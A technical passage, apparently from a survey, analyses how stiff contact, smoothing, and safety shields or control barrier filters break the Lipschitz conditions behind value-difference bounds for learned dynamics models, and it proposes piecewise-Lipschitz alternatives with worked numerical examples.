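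The value function can have a moderate slope even when the condition fails, because the balls come back together after the bounce. The stiffer spring has a slope ten times as large, but the ball spends only a tenth as long in contact. If the reward depends on velocity with slope 1 and the agent samples the state every 10 ms, one bounce adds about 200d to the difference in total reward between two balls that start d apart, averaged over the timing of the samples. This holds for either spring and for a rigid floor. Multiplying K_P over successive steps leaves out this recovery. There is no recovery at the table edge, so the value function can be discontinuous there.

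The jump also limits the model's accuracy, because any continuous model must be wrong by at least half the jump (4.43 m/s here) for some state near a rigid impact. With K_V = 100 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case value-difference bound therefore stays above 43,000 however long we train the model.

### How stiffness affects learning

Parmar and colleagues isolated the effect of stiffness by simulating tosses of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and changing only the contact stiffness. They set k/m to 100, 300 and 2,500, so √(k/m) was 10, 17 and 50 per second. The cube's maximum penetration into the ground averaged 40, 26 and 12 mm, respectively. The stiffest setting is close to MuJoCo's default, but real rigid objects deform far less.

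For each stiffness, the researchers generated 10,000 training tosses and tuned the networks separately. The networks predicted the cube's next velocity from its 16 most recent states, which included measurement noise. The researchers also ran the exact simulator from the same noisy states. Even a perfect model makes errors if it starts from the wrong state, and stiff contact magnifies those errors. The simulator's single-step squared error was 0.0836 for the hard setting and 0.0032 for the soft one.

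That explains only about half of the networks' training error in the hard setting. With plenty of data, the remaining training error and the gap between training and test error were both about ten times as large for hard contact as for soft. Going from 50 to 5,000 training tosses reduced this gap by a factor of more than 100 for the soft and medium settings, but by less than 10 for the hard one. When predicting 50 steps ahead, about a third of a second, hard-contact models trained on 5,000 tosses were worse than soft-contact models trained on 50.

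The experiment covers one unactuated object in simulation, so the factor of 100 may not carry over to other machines. But a modest increase in stiffness, which reduced the sinking depth from 40 mm to 12 mm, was enough to produce the gap. Parmar and colleagues attribute part of the gap to neural networks' tendency to fit the smoothest function consistent with the data.

Part of the difficulty comes from how we score predictions. Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, analyse a mass that falls onto the ground and stops, where the only unknown is the height of the ground, θ. In a standard simulation with time step Δt, a mass at height z that reaches the ground during the step gets the velocity

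$$v'=\frac{\theta-z}{\Delta t}$$

so that it ends the step exactly at ground level. The slope with respect to θ is 1/Δt, or 200 per second for a 5 ms step. Halving the step doubles the slope, although the physics is the same.

Their bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. K_P is a constant with respect to states, but the impact makes both large. If the loss is the squared prediction error, the parameter constant contains the factor 1/Δt. They propose a violation loss instead, which is computed by finding a contact force that explains the observed motion and penalizing both the mismatch and any breach of the contact rules, such as a force acting at a distance. The Lipschitz constant of this loss stays bounded as the time step shrinks. For the falling mass, the violation loss needs less than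 a hundredth of the data to reach the same bound. Both data requirements come from upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that ordinary training needs that much more data.

The violation loss also limits the graph distance, which is the distance from a measured input-output pair to the nearest pair the model could produce. If a model of the bouncing ball puts the floor 1 mm too high, its velocity can be wrong by 8.86 m/s at the moment of impact. Its graph distance is still only a millimetre or two, because the model would predict the measured velocity for a ball that started slightly higher. Graph distance is a reasonable score for a model with noisy inputs, but it can't simply replace the transition loss in a value-difference bound, which compares the real and predicted next states from the same starting state.

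### Models with contact built in

*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) trains networks to learn the signed distance between a cube's corners and the ground, along with the contact Jacobians, which relate the object's velocity to the velocity at each contact point. The distances change smoothly as the cube moves, even when its velocity jumps at impact, so the networks don't have to represent the jump. A standard contact simulator then computes the impulses.

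For training, they use a loss of the violation type. For each observed transition, it finds the contact impulses that best satisfy four requirements:

- The impulses explain the measured change in velocity.
- They act only where bodies touch.
- They prevent bodies from sinking into each other.
- Friction opposes sliding.

Because the next state is already known, finding these impulses is a convex problem that a solver can handle reliably. The method needs no force or touch sensors.

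Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method, ContactNets, on 570 real tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube tracked by three cameras. With 32 training tosses, their models predicted position at least about as well as the best ordinary network trained on 256 tosses, and they predicted rotation better. In the version that represents the cube by its corners, the predicted cube sank into the ground by just under 2% of its width on average, compared with more than 20% for the ordinary network. They report realistic impacts after training on 60 seconds of data. The method assumes rigid bodies, known motion between contacts and collisions without rebound, so it excludes the bouncing ball.

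*Learning Contact Dynamics using Physically Structured Neural Networks* (Hochlehnert, Sæmundsson and colleagues, 2021) builds a rebound law into the network. One part learns the smooth forces, another predicts whether bodies are touching, and a fixed formula reverses the velocity at contact. On a simulated bouncing ball, the average prediction error was 1.9, compared with 6.6 for a standard residual network. For two colliding pendulums, the errors were 0.4 and 1.6.

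These results depended on a touch signal during training. In one bouncing-ball comparison, the error was 0.067 with the signal and 7.6 without it, worse than the standard network's 6.8. Without the signal, the network couldn't distinguish collisions from measurement noise. Giving the signal to a standard network didn't solve the problem, and on the pendulums it increased the average error to 3.5.

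More recent models also keep contact separate. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) takes contact information from a collision detector and learns only the robot's response. *FlashNeRD* (2026) builds on it and runs up to 55 times faster than an optimized version of the earlier model, with better accuracy over long predictions. A planner using *FlashNeRD* got a robot onto all six test platforms, while planning with the earlier model, which allows contact only at fixed points, got it onto one. In *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026), explicit contact information reduced long-run prediction errors in manipulation tasks. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) trains a network on data from a MuJoCo model fitted to real motion, and the network matches the MuJoCo model's accuracy.

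These figures are averages or task scores. They support using such models for planning but don't bound the worst-case transition loss. A model with explicit contact still has the velocity jump, and if its floor is 1 mm too high, its worst velocity error is the whole 8.86 m/s. Its average error can still be tiny, because crossing 1 mm at 4.43 m/s takes only 0.23 ms. With samples every 10 ms, about 2% of bounces have a sample in that interval. With one bounce every 0.9 seconds, the velocity error from this source averages about 0.002 m/s per step.

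### Smoothing the simulator

Suh and colleagues smooth the dynamics f by averaging over random disturbances w:

$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_w\big[f(x+w)\big]$$

Averaging over randomly disturbed copies of the system turns a jump into a slope, but it also creates forces at a distance, because some of the copies touch an object that the original doesn't. It also blurs the boundary between sticking and sliding. Forces at a distance are helpful for planning. If a robot hand isn't touching a box, the smoothed model's gradient can show that moving closer would help, while the exact model's gradient can't. In tests on pushing and tipping boxes, a planner with smoothed gradients succeeded from such starting points, while the same planner with exact gradients made no progress. The noise is reduced as planning proceeds so that the solution fits the original system.

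If f jumps, estimating the smoothed slope by averaging sampled slopes misses the jump, because the slope is zero or moderate at almost every sampled point. Differences between function values at separate points do detect the jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) finds that simulator gradients can speed up training for Lipschitz systems with moderate slopes, but may hurt it for stiff or nearly discontinuous ones. Measuring the variance of the gradients doesn't reveal the resulting bias.

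Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ turns a jump of size J into a slope of at most J/(σ√(2π)). For the ball's 8.86 m/s jump and σ = 1 cm, this bound is about 350 per second. Reducing it to 1.01 would require σ = 3.5 m, more than three times the height of the drop.

Aditya, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bundled Contact Gradients*, measured how much realism a soft simulator loses. They trained a humanoid robot to run, jump, fight and dance in a simulator that multiplies each contact impulse by

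$$s(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa d}}$$

where d is the penetration depth. With d in metres, a foot 1 cm above the ground gets a factor of 0.38 at κ = 50 and 0.05 at κ = 300. They then tested the policies in MuJoCo, with five runs per motion.

| κ in training | Falls in MuJoCo, all four motions | Extra foot penetration in training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 of 20 | 10.6 to 13.5 mm |
| 100 | 16 of 20 | 8.1 to 10.8 mm |
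| 300 | 0 of 20 | 2.9 to 3.4 mm |

Training at κ = 300 used smoothing only at strong contacts, where ten slightly disturbed copies of the motion were averaged. The resulting policies also worked on a real robot without further training. The falls show that a policy can depend on a simulator's softness, although MuJoCo's contacts are also softer than real ones.

### Separate modes and a different metric

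A hybrid model separates the jump from the smooth dynamics. It has a smooth model for each contact mode, a guard that specifies when the mode changes, and a reset that gives the new state. The ball's guard is "height 0 and moving down", and its reset reverses the velocity. Each smooth model can have a moderate Lipschitz constant, so the usual bounds apply within a mode. Close to a guard, the real system and the model may be in different modes, and the error is then as large as the jump. The method also scales badly, since ten contacts that can each be open, sticking or sliding give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, though geometry may rule out many of them.

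The other option is to change the metric so that the reset no longer counts as a jump. *Metrization and Simulation of Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Burden, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) sets the distance between a state on a guard and its image after the reset to zero. The distance between any two states is the length of the shortest path between them, and passing through a reset adds no length. For the ball, the states at the floor moving down at 4.43 m/s and moving up at 4.43 m/s become a single point, so its motion is continuous.

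This greatly reduces the transition loss. If the model's floor is 1 mm too high, the worst case is a real ball still falling at a height of 1 mm while the predicted ball is already rising. The shortest path between the two states goes down 1 mm, through the reset and up 1 mm, so they are about 2 mm apart.

The value function must be Lipschitz under the new metric, so it has to be the same just before and just after an impact. The expected future reward usually satisfies this, because the impact takes no time. A reward that depends only on height also stays the same, but a reward for upward velocity jumps at the reset, as would a safety score that depends on the direction of motion.

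Burden and colleagues designed the metric to prove that simulations converge, not to transfer guarantees from learned models. Their convergence theorem requires the motion to depend continuously on the initial state and control inputs, and they know of no general test for this. They give the example that continuity can fail when a path touches a guard tangentially, since nearby paths may miss it. For the mass near a wall, grazing motion is still continuous, but the square-root slope remains because the two velocities stay different after the mass leaves the wall. The metric doesn't help at the table edge either, because the beads end up in different places.

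### What a proof about a smoothed model covers

Suppose someone proves a property of a modelled 1 kg ball with a stiffness-to-mass ratio k/m of 10,000 s⁻², but the real ball's ratio is 1,000,000 s⁻². Both balls arrive at u = 1 m/s and rebound at the same speed, so a proof that the modelled ball never rises above 6 cm also holds for the real one. The peak force is u√(km), which is 100 N for the modelled ball and 1,000 N for the real one, so a proven limit of 200 N fails for the real ball at every bounce. Guarantees about timing also transfer badly, because the modelled ball spends 28 ms longer in each contact and is more than a full bounce behind after ten bounces.

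A small loss against the smoothed simulator doesn't guarantee a small loss against the real system. By the triangle inequality, the transition loss against the real system is at most the loss against the simulator plus the distance between the simulator and the real system. Training reduces only the first term. At a jump of size J, the second is about J/2 in the worst case, whatever the smoothing scale σ.

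Averaging over states doesn't avoid the trade-off between error and slope. If ρ is the share of visited states per metre near the contact boundary, smoothing a jump of size J with a Gaussian of standard deviation σ causes an average error of about 0.8Jσρ and a steepest slope of J/(σ√(2π)). Their product, J²ρ/π, doesn't depend on σ, so halving the smoothing width halves the average error but doubles the steepest slope.

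Noise in the real system does not help if the model predicts only an average. Suppose sensor noise or vibration makes the ball equally likely to be rising or falling at 4.43 m/s. The smoothed model predicts a velocity of zero, which never occurs, and the Kantorovich distance between this prediction and the true distribution is 4.43 m/s. To use the noise as the earlier sections did, the model has to predict both outcomes with their probabilities.

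The smoothed model is accurate away from contact boundaries. For the ball, the error is about 0.012 m/s at 3σ from the boundary and a few micrometres per second at 5σ. A guarantee for a vehicle that must never touch anything can therefore transfer, provided its runs stay that far from contact. A walking robot must cross the boundary at every step, so a proof about its smoothed model transfers only for quantities that smoothing barely changes, such as rebound height in the ball example.

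## Shielded policies and the jumps that overrides create

A shield can add a jump to a system whose physics is smooth, because two nearly identical states may lie on opposite sides of the boundary where the override begins. The value-difference bound then has the same problem as it does when a ball bounces, since its constant K_P describes the transitions with the policy included.

### The closed-loop constant

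Let f(s, a) be the next state after action a in state s. Suppose that moving the state by a distance d moves the next state by at most K_state·d, and that changing the action by an amount e moves it by at most K_action·e. Under a K_policy-Lipschitz policy π, two states a distance d apart receive actions at most K_policy·d apart. Changing the state first and then the action gives

$$\big\|f(s_1,\pi(s_1))-f(s_2,\pi(s_2))\big\| \le \big(K_{\text{state}}+K_{\text{action}}K_{\text{policy}}\big)\,d$$

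The bracket is an upper bound on the closed-loop Lipschitz constant. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive the continuous-time version, L_f(1 + L_π), using a single constant L_f for both state and action.

For the cart, K_state and K_action are both 1, so at γ = 0.99 the sum stays below 1/γ only if K_policy is below 0.0101. The true constant can be smaller than the sum, as it was for the parking policy, because the changes in state and action may partly cancel.

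The cart can now move only one metre forward or one metre back. The learned policy always moves forward. If that move would end past the cliff edge at 10 m, a shield substitutes a backup policy that moves back. The dynamics have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the learned policy and the backup each have a constant of 0, and the cart never goes over the edge.

A cart at 8.9995 m moves forward to 9.9995 m. A cart one millimetre ahead of it, at 9.0005 m, would pass the 10 m limit, so the shield sends it back to 8.0005 m. The two carts are now 2 m apart, about 2,000 times as far as before. If they had started a micrometre apart on either side of the 9 m line, the factor would be 2 million. It grows without limit as the starting gap shrinks, so K_policy is infinite. A switching shield avoids such a jump only if the policy and the backup choose the same action at the line where the shield switches between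 them.

Small model errors grow in the same way. If the real cart is at 9.005 m and the predicted cart is at 8.995 m, the shield overrides the action for one and not the other, and a 1 cm error grows to nearly 2 m in one step.

From then on, one cart alternates between 8.9995 m and 9.9995 m and the other between 9.0005 m and 8.0005 m. The effect on value depends on the reward. If the reward is the position in metres, the carts' values at γ = 0.99 differ by about 99. With the parking reward −|x − 9|, the values are equal because both carts are equally far from 9 m at every step.

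This endless back-and-forth is a crude form of chattering. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) point out that control laws that act only at the boundary of the safe set are discontinuous and may chatter. They propose instead to limit how fast the system may approach the boundary.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

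A shield can keep the cart from going over the cliff without creating a jump. If the cart can make any move of up to a metre, the smallest correction that keeps it safe is to shorten the forward move to 10 − x when x is above 9. The next position is then the smaller of x + 1 and 10, which is 1-Lipschitz in x.

A control barrier function extends this idea to other systems. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the controller must not let h fall faster than κh per second, for some chosen rate κ. Consider a system with state x and input u that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f now stands for the motion without any input. Then h changes at the rate L_f h + L_g h·u. The term L_f h comes from the system's own motion, and L_g h measures how strongly each input affects h. Given a proposed input u₀, the filter chooses the nearest input that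 satisfies

$$L_fh+L_gh\,u+\kappa h\ge 0$$

With one such constraint the answer has a formula:

$$u=u_0+\frac{\max(0,-r)}{\|L_gh\|^2}\,(L_gh)^\top,\qquad r=L_fh+L_gh\,u_0+\kappa h$$

Here r is the margin by which the proposed input satisfies the constraint. If r is positive, the filter leaves the input unchanged. If r is negative, the filter corrects exactly the shortfall, so the correction grows from zero without a jump.

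Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, proved that this filter is locally Lipschitz for u₀ = 0. They assume:

- f, g and the derivative of h are locally Lipschitz.
- L_g h is never zero, so the input always affects the rate of change of h directly. Control engineers call this relative degree one.
- There is one barrier, and the inputs have no limits.

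The proof builds the formula from locally Lipschitz parts. The function max(0, −r) is 1-Lipschitz in r, 1/‖L_g h‖² is locally Lipschitz wherever L_g h isn't zero, and sums and products of locally Lipschitz functions are locally Lipschitz. The proof also covers a locally Lipschitz proposed input, which can be treated as part of f.

The safety theorem depends on this result because it assumes a Lipschitz controller, which ensures that the equations of motion have exactly one solution from each starting state. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023) add in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* that a weaker property is sometimes enough. For example, controllers that project the motion onto a convex safe set are discontinuous but still keep the system inside it.

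Suppose the cart's input is its speed and h = 10 − x. The filter then limits the speed to κ(10 − x). If the proposed speed is 1 m/s and κ = 1 per second, the filter starts to slow the cart at 9 m. If κ = 10 per second, it starts at 9.9 m, and the commanded speed changes ten times as fast with position.

A large κ also limits the harm from an inaccurate model. If the real cart drifts towards the edge 1 cm/s faster than the model predicts, h can fall no lower than −0.01/κ, which is 1 cm past the edge at κ = 1 and 1 mm at κ = 10. Xu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind and test it on simulated cruise control, where a car must stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. With unmodelled road slopes of up to 10% and κ = 5, the theoretical limit on the shortfall in the gap is 0.353 m, and the simulated shortfall came within a millimetre of it. Transferring this guarantee from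 the model to the real car requires no bound on the slope of a value function.

### How the filter can lose its Lipschitz property

L_g h becomes zero in an ordinary braking problem. Suppose the input is the cart's acceleration a, and h = 10 − x − v²/4 is the distance left after braking at 2 m/s² from speed v. Then L_g h = −v/2, which is zero when the cart stands still, and the constraint for a moving cart is

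$$a\le\frac{2\kappa h}{v}-2$$

With κ = 1, a speed of 1 mm/s and a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter brakes at 2 m/s² if h = 0 and leaves the proposal unchanged if h = 1.5 mm. These states are 1.5 mm apart, but their accelerations differ by 3 m/s². Dividing the speed and both values of h by a thousand gives the same difference for states a thousand times closer, so the filter has no Lipschitz constant near the point where the cart stands still at the edge.

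High-order barrier functions constrain higher derivatives of h, so they can handle an input that acts only on acceleration. In *High-order Barrier Functions*, Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021) allow the relative degree to vary within the safe set and modify the constraint so that the resulting controller is still locally Lipschitz.

Input limits can instead make the input change very steeply. Suppose a robot has a strong motor and a weak one, each with inputs between −1 and 1, and the barrier requires u₁ + 0.01u₂ ≥ b, where b depends on the state. While b is below 1, the smallest sufficient input uses the strong motor almost alone. Once that motor reaches its limit, the weak one must supply the rest. As b rises from 1 to 1.01, u₂ rises from about 0.01 to 1, a slope of about 100. If the weak motor's effect shrinks to zero in some states, the slope grows without bound. Above b = 1.01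 no input satisfies the constraint, so the software needs a fallback, and switching to it can make the input jump again.

*Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an allowed input exists in a given state, for one barrier and a separate limit on each input. With n inputs, its algorithm finds the best allowed input after at most 2n breakpoints. An engineer can therefore tell an impossible constraint from a solver failure, but the test does not limit how steeply the input changes with the state.

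Several barriers can conflict with one another in the same way that a barrier can conflict with an input limit. Schneeberger, Mastellone and Dörfler (2024), in *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions*, prove that filters with several barriers are locally Lipschitz continuous if the constraints that bind at any moment are linearly independent. In the two-motor example, the barrier constraint and the limit on u₁ come closer to being parallel as the weak motor's effect shrinks. Schneeberger and colleagues argue that independence holds for almost all polynomial barriers and is easy to check. Letting the filter violate a constraint with a penalty can also enforce independence, but they warn that this may compromise safety.

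*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) stresses that safety requires a locally Lipschitz controller as well as an allowed input in every state, and it proves the Lipschitz property separately for its own filter. A smooth objective and smooth constraints don't guarantee this property. Mestres and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Robinson in which the controller may not be locally Lipschitz even though the objective and constraints are twice differentiable, the objective is strongly convex and the set of allowed inputs has an interior.

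A value-difference bound needs a known closed-loop Lipschitz constant below 1/γ, so local Lipschitz continuity is not enough. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) provides such a constant in a restricted case. If the dynamics are linear and each barrier is a linear function plus a constant, the filter consists of linear pieces and its Lipschitz constant can be computed directly.

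*Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) smooths the input in time. An optimizer chooses an auxiliary input, which passes through a low-pass filter before it reaches the machine, and additional barrier functions keep the filtered input within its limits. The method was tested in simulation on a wheeled robot steering around a disc. When the robot's initial heading was 15 degrees, a simpler method that penalizes changes between successive inputs had no solution, while the filtered version reached the goal with a smoother input.

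The theorem's Lipschitz constant refers to time, not to the state, and the theorem assumes that a Lipschitz auxiliary input satisfying all the constraints exists. With steering limits of −5 and 5 radians per second and a design constant of 1, the steering input can change at a rate of at most 10 radians per second per second. If the auxiliary input jumped between two neighbouring states, the steering inputs from those states could still differ by almost 1 radian per second after one step of 0.1 seconds, however close the states were.

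### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Some jumps are unavoidable if a policy must always avoid collisions. Suppose vehicles start side by side across a road, drive forward at the same speed and approach an obstacle in the middle. The leftmost vehicle passes on the left and the rightmost on the right. If the closed loop is continuous, a vehicle's sideways position when it draws level with the obstacle is a continuous function of its starting position. By the intermediate value theorem, a vehicle starting somewhere in between hits the obstacle.

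A continuous policy could avoid this by sending every vehicle round the same side, at the price of a longer route for some. Even that fails if the starting states surround the obstacle. Zou and colleagues prove this with an argument about loops:

1. Take a closed loop of starting states that encircles the obstacle.
2. Let every state on the loop move under the same continuous policy. At each moment the states still form a closed loop, because neighbours stay neighbours.
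3. Suppose that no state ever touches the obstacle and that all of them reach the goal region by time T.
4. If the goal region has no hole, the loop can now shrink to a single point without touching the obstacle.
5. Steps 2 to 4 together shrink the original loop to a point without crossing the obstacle, which is impossible for a loop that encircles it.

So at least one starting state leads to a collision or fails to reach the goal in time.

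Control theorists knew the underlying obstruction long before Zou and colleagues presented this as a new finding for safe reinforcement learning. Sontag illustrates it in *Stability and Stabilization* with a dog that has to get round a rectangle to reach a cat and must somewhere make a discontinuous choice between left and right. He traces the general fact to a theorem of Milnor's. If a smooth system settles at a stable point, the set of starting states from which it does so must be a smoothly deformed copy of the whole space, and a plane with a hole isn't one.

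The Lipschitz constant sets a minimum width for the range of starting positions that fail. Suppose vehicles pass on both sides of an obstacle 1 m wide. Because the closed loop is continuous, the sideways position at the obstacle must take every value across that metre as the starting position varies. With a closed-loop constant K per step and 50 steps to the obstacle, starting positions a distance d apart end at most K⁵⁰d apart, so the failing starting positions cover at least 1/K⁵⁰ metres.

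| Closed-loop constant per step | Discount factor must be below | Largest growth in 50 steps | Starting positions that collide, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.990 | 1.6 times | 61 cm |
| 1.05 | 0.952 | 11 times | 8.7 cm |
| 1.1 | 0.909 | 117 times | 8.5 mm |
| 1.2 | 0.833 | 9,100 times | 0.11 mm |

For this task, a policy smooth enough for the value-difference bound at γ = 0.99 is certain to be dangerous. A steeper policy fails so rarely that random tests may miss the failures. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, a continuous policy appeared to satisfy the constraints in ordinary evaluation and failed only when it started less than a centimetre from the centre line. They also tested a warehouse robot driving at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. The continuous policy avoided the obstacle when the robot started to the side but hit it from a central start. Their own policy, which learns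 several candidate actions and takes the one with the highest weight, avoided the obstacle from every start they tried.

The argument also applies to barrier filters. If a robot heads straight for the centre of a round obstacle, the filter's correction points straight back, so the robot stops safely in front of the obstacle but never reaches its goal. According to *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023), any continuous feedback that depends only on the state leaves at least one such saddle point per obstacle, so it can at best reach the goal from almost every starting point.

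If a controller jumps at the centre line, a noisy position sensor can make it alternate between left and right until the vehicle hits the obstacle. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) prevents this rapid switching with hysteresis. Its controller has one mode that steers towards the target and another that avoids the obstacle, and the conditions for entering and leaving a mode differ, so a small disturbance can't immediately reverse a switch. The discontinuity remains, but the controller reaches the target from every starting point. For a transfer bound, the mode has to be part of the state, and two vehicles in the same place but in different modes can then take quite different paths.

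### The shield and the data

Overrides affect the transition loss as well as the Lipschitz constant. Engineers usually measure the losses on data from an earlier policy, and the *Deep SPI* bound covers only new policies close to it. Both policies must have the same possible actions in every state, and at γ = 0.99 the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities must stay within about 1% of 1.

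A shield that forbids an action reduces its probability to zero, which breaks the condition even if it happens in only one state. Suppose that near the edge, the old policy moved forward with probability 0.9 and stopped with probability 0.1. If the shield now forbids moving forward, stopping becomes ten times as likely, but the condition limits the change to a factor of about 1.01. If the old policy never stopped there, the data contain no examples of what stopping does there.

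The condition is stricter than the value-gap bound needs. Its recursion uses only the upper limit on the ratio, so removing a rare action does little harm. If the old policy chose an action 0.5% of the time and the shield spreads that probability proportionally over the other actions, their ratios rise to 1.005, which doubles the bound.

Collecting the data under the same shield solves the problem of unequal support, since neither policy can then choose a forbidden action. The losses are also measured on the states that the shielded agent visits. But such data contain nothing about the forbidden actions, so they can't be used to check whether the shield is right to forbid them. An adaptive shield, like the one Brorholt and colleagues recompute as the agent explores, changes which actions are allowed. If it later allows an action that it used to forbid in some states, the model has no data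 on that action in those states.

The theorem also assumes that the policy depends only on the latent state. If the shield checks the real state, the shielded policy can choose different actions in two real states with the same encoding, so the theorem does not cover it.

An engineer can avoid both difficulties by treating a shield that corrects actions after the agent has proposed them as part of the environment. If σ(s, a) is the action that the shield passes on when the agent proposes a, the agent faces an environment with transitions

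$$P_\sigma(\cdot\,|\,s,a)=P\big(\cdot\,|\,s,\sigma(s,a)\big)$$

The agent may propose any action, so the shield never changes the support of its policy. The data must record both the proposed and the executed actions. Changing the shield creates a new environment in which the old losses no longer apply.

The model then has to learn dynamics that contain the jump. If the policy always proposes to move the two-move cart forward, the next position drops by 2 m at x = 9. If the encoder leaves positions unchanged, a latent model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must be wrong by at least 1 m next to the line. Even the best such model is wrong by half a metre on average over the surrounding metre. If the engineer instead models only the cart and applies the known shield inside the model, the transition loss stays at 1 cm but the closed-loop constant is infinite. The shield that shortens the forward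 move avoids both problems because the environment with that shield is 1-Lipschitz.

The choice between these two shields also matters for an optimal policy, whose value function can be Lipschitz even if its actions jump. Hinderer's theorem covers this case if the set of allowed actions changes gradually with the state. The set changes gradually when the shield shortens moves, as in the earlier example of a cart that may not pass 10 m. If the cart has only two moves, the set jumps at 9 m from "forward or back" to "back" alone, a Hausdorff distance of 2 m, so the condition fails.

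A probabilistic shield over continuous actions can behave in either way. If it allows every action whose risk is below a limit, the edge of the allowed set moves at the rate

$$\frac{\text{change in risk per unit of state}}{\text{change in risk per unit of action}}$$

This rate is small where the action strongly affects the risk and grows without bound as that effect approaches zero, so the denominator plays the same role as L_g h in the barrier filter. In front of an obstacle, the allowed steering angles form two separate ranges, one to the left and one to the right. As the vehicle drifts left, the range on the right narrows to a single angle and then vanishes. When it vanishes, the set of allowed actions jumps by the whole gap between the ranges. If passing on the right was the better route, the optimal value can jump there too.

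## Guarantees under weaker conditions than Lipschitz continuity

Impacts and shield overrides often produce a value function that is smooth over most of the state space but jumps at a few boundaries. Such a function has no finite Lipschitz constant K, so the bound K·W does not apply, even if the system hardly ever comes near a jump. A weaker condition treats the smooth part and the jump separately, so the jump affects the bound only through probability mass that might cross it.

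### A jump between two smooth pieces

A function V is piecewise Lipschitz if boundaries divide its inputs into regions and V is K-Lipschitz within each region. Take two regions, and let J be the largest jump across the boundary between them. If P and Q are distributions at Kantorovich distance W, then for any distance r

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_P V-\mathbb{E}_Q V\Big|\;\le\;K\,W+J\left(\frac{W}{r}+\Pr_Q(\text{within } r \text{ of the boundary})\right)$$

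The proof uses the pairs (x, y) matched by a transport plan that turns P into Q with an average movement of W.

1. If x and y are on the same side, V(x) and V(y) differ by at most K·d(x, y).
2. If they are on opposite sides, the difference is at most K·d(x, y) + J.
3. Averaging over all pairs gives K·W plus J times the probability that a pair straddles the boundary.
4. Some straddling pairs are at least r apart. The average distance is W, so by Markov's inequality these make up at most a share W/r of all pairs.
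5. In every other straddling pair, y is within r of the boundary, and Q gives the probability of that.

Steps 2 and 5 rely on the geometry of the state space. There must be a path of length d(x, y) between x and y that stays inside the state space, such as a straight line in a convex region. The path then meets the boundary, so y is no farther from the boundary than from x. The latent bit strings used for model checking have no such paths. K must also hold for any two states on the same side of the boundary, with distance measured in a straight line. Two positions on either side of a thin wall may be a millimetre apart and have very different values, so the wall must count as a boundary even if a robot can drive round it. With more than two regions, J must cover all the jumps a single path can cross.

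The argument also works with P and Q swapped, so an engineer can compute the last probability from the model. With K = 0 and J = 1, the result is essentially the ramp bound for failure probabilities.

Suppose a cart parked at position x, in metres, receives a reward of −|x − 9| per step, less 1 if it is short of a gate at 5 m. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, its value function has a slope of at most K = 100 per metre on each side of the gate and a jump of 100 at the gate. Suppose also that the model's distribution of stopping positions is a distance W = 1 cm from the real one, so K·W = 1.

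| Where the model puts the stopping position | r | Bound on the error in value |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 m from the gate | 1 m | 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 |
| Anywhere on the 10 m track, equally likely | 20 cm | 1 + 100 × (0.05 + 0.04) = 10 |
| Exactly 5 cm from the gate | 5 cm | 1 + 100 × 0.2 = 21 |
| At the gate | any | 1 + 100 = 101 |

The last row uses the fact that no probability exceeds 1. If every real outcome is within 1 cm of its predicted counterpart, rather than only on average, the term W/r disappears and r can be 1 cm. The value in the second row then falls from 10 to 1.2.

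### Counting visits near the boundary

The inequality can replace the duality step in the recursion for the value gap. If the latent value function is piecewise Lipschitz, the average gap over the states that a policy visits in the long run is at most

$$\frac{L_R+\gamma\big(K L_P+J\,(L_P/r+p_r)\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

where p_r is the share of steps at which the encoded real state is within r of the boundary. One number is enough because the next state follows the same long-run distribution as the current one. An engineer can count it in a log of the real system.

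The count of visits near the boundary has to be very low. With J = 1 and K = 0, L_P/r + p_r replaces the total variation loss, so the earlier limit of about 0.0005 (for an average error of 0.05 in a probability at γ = 0.99) applies to it. If the two terms are equal and r is 10 cm, the transition loss can be at most 25 micrometres, and the system can come near the boundary at most about once in 4,000 steps. Supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes a log of about 12,000 independent steps without a near visit. The log would have to be longer if its steps come from one run, because consecutive steps aren't independent.

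The engineer also has to know where the value function jumps, and it can jump where the reward doesn't. Suppose the cart moves 20 cm forward per step and pays the fine at every step until it passes the gate. A cart that starts just short of 4.8 m incurs one more fine than a cart that starts just beyond it, so the value jumps at 4.8 m, and also at 4.6 m, 4.4 m and so on. About 30% of positions short of the gate are therefore within 3 cm of a jump.

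### Almost Lipschitz functions

A function f is almost Lipschitz if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a finite constant K(ε) such that

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le K(\varepsilon)\,d(x,y)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y$$

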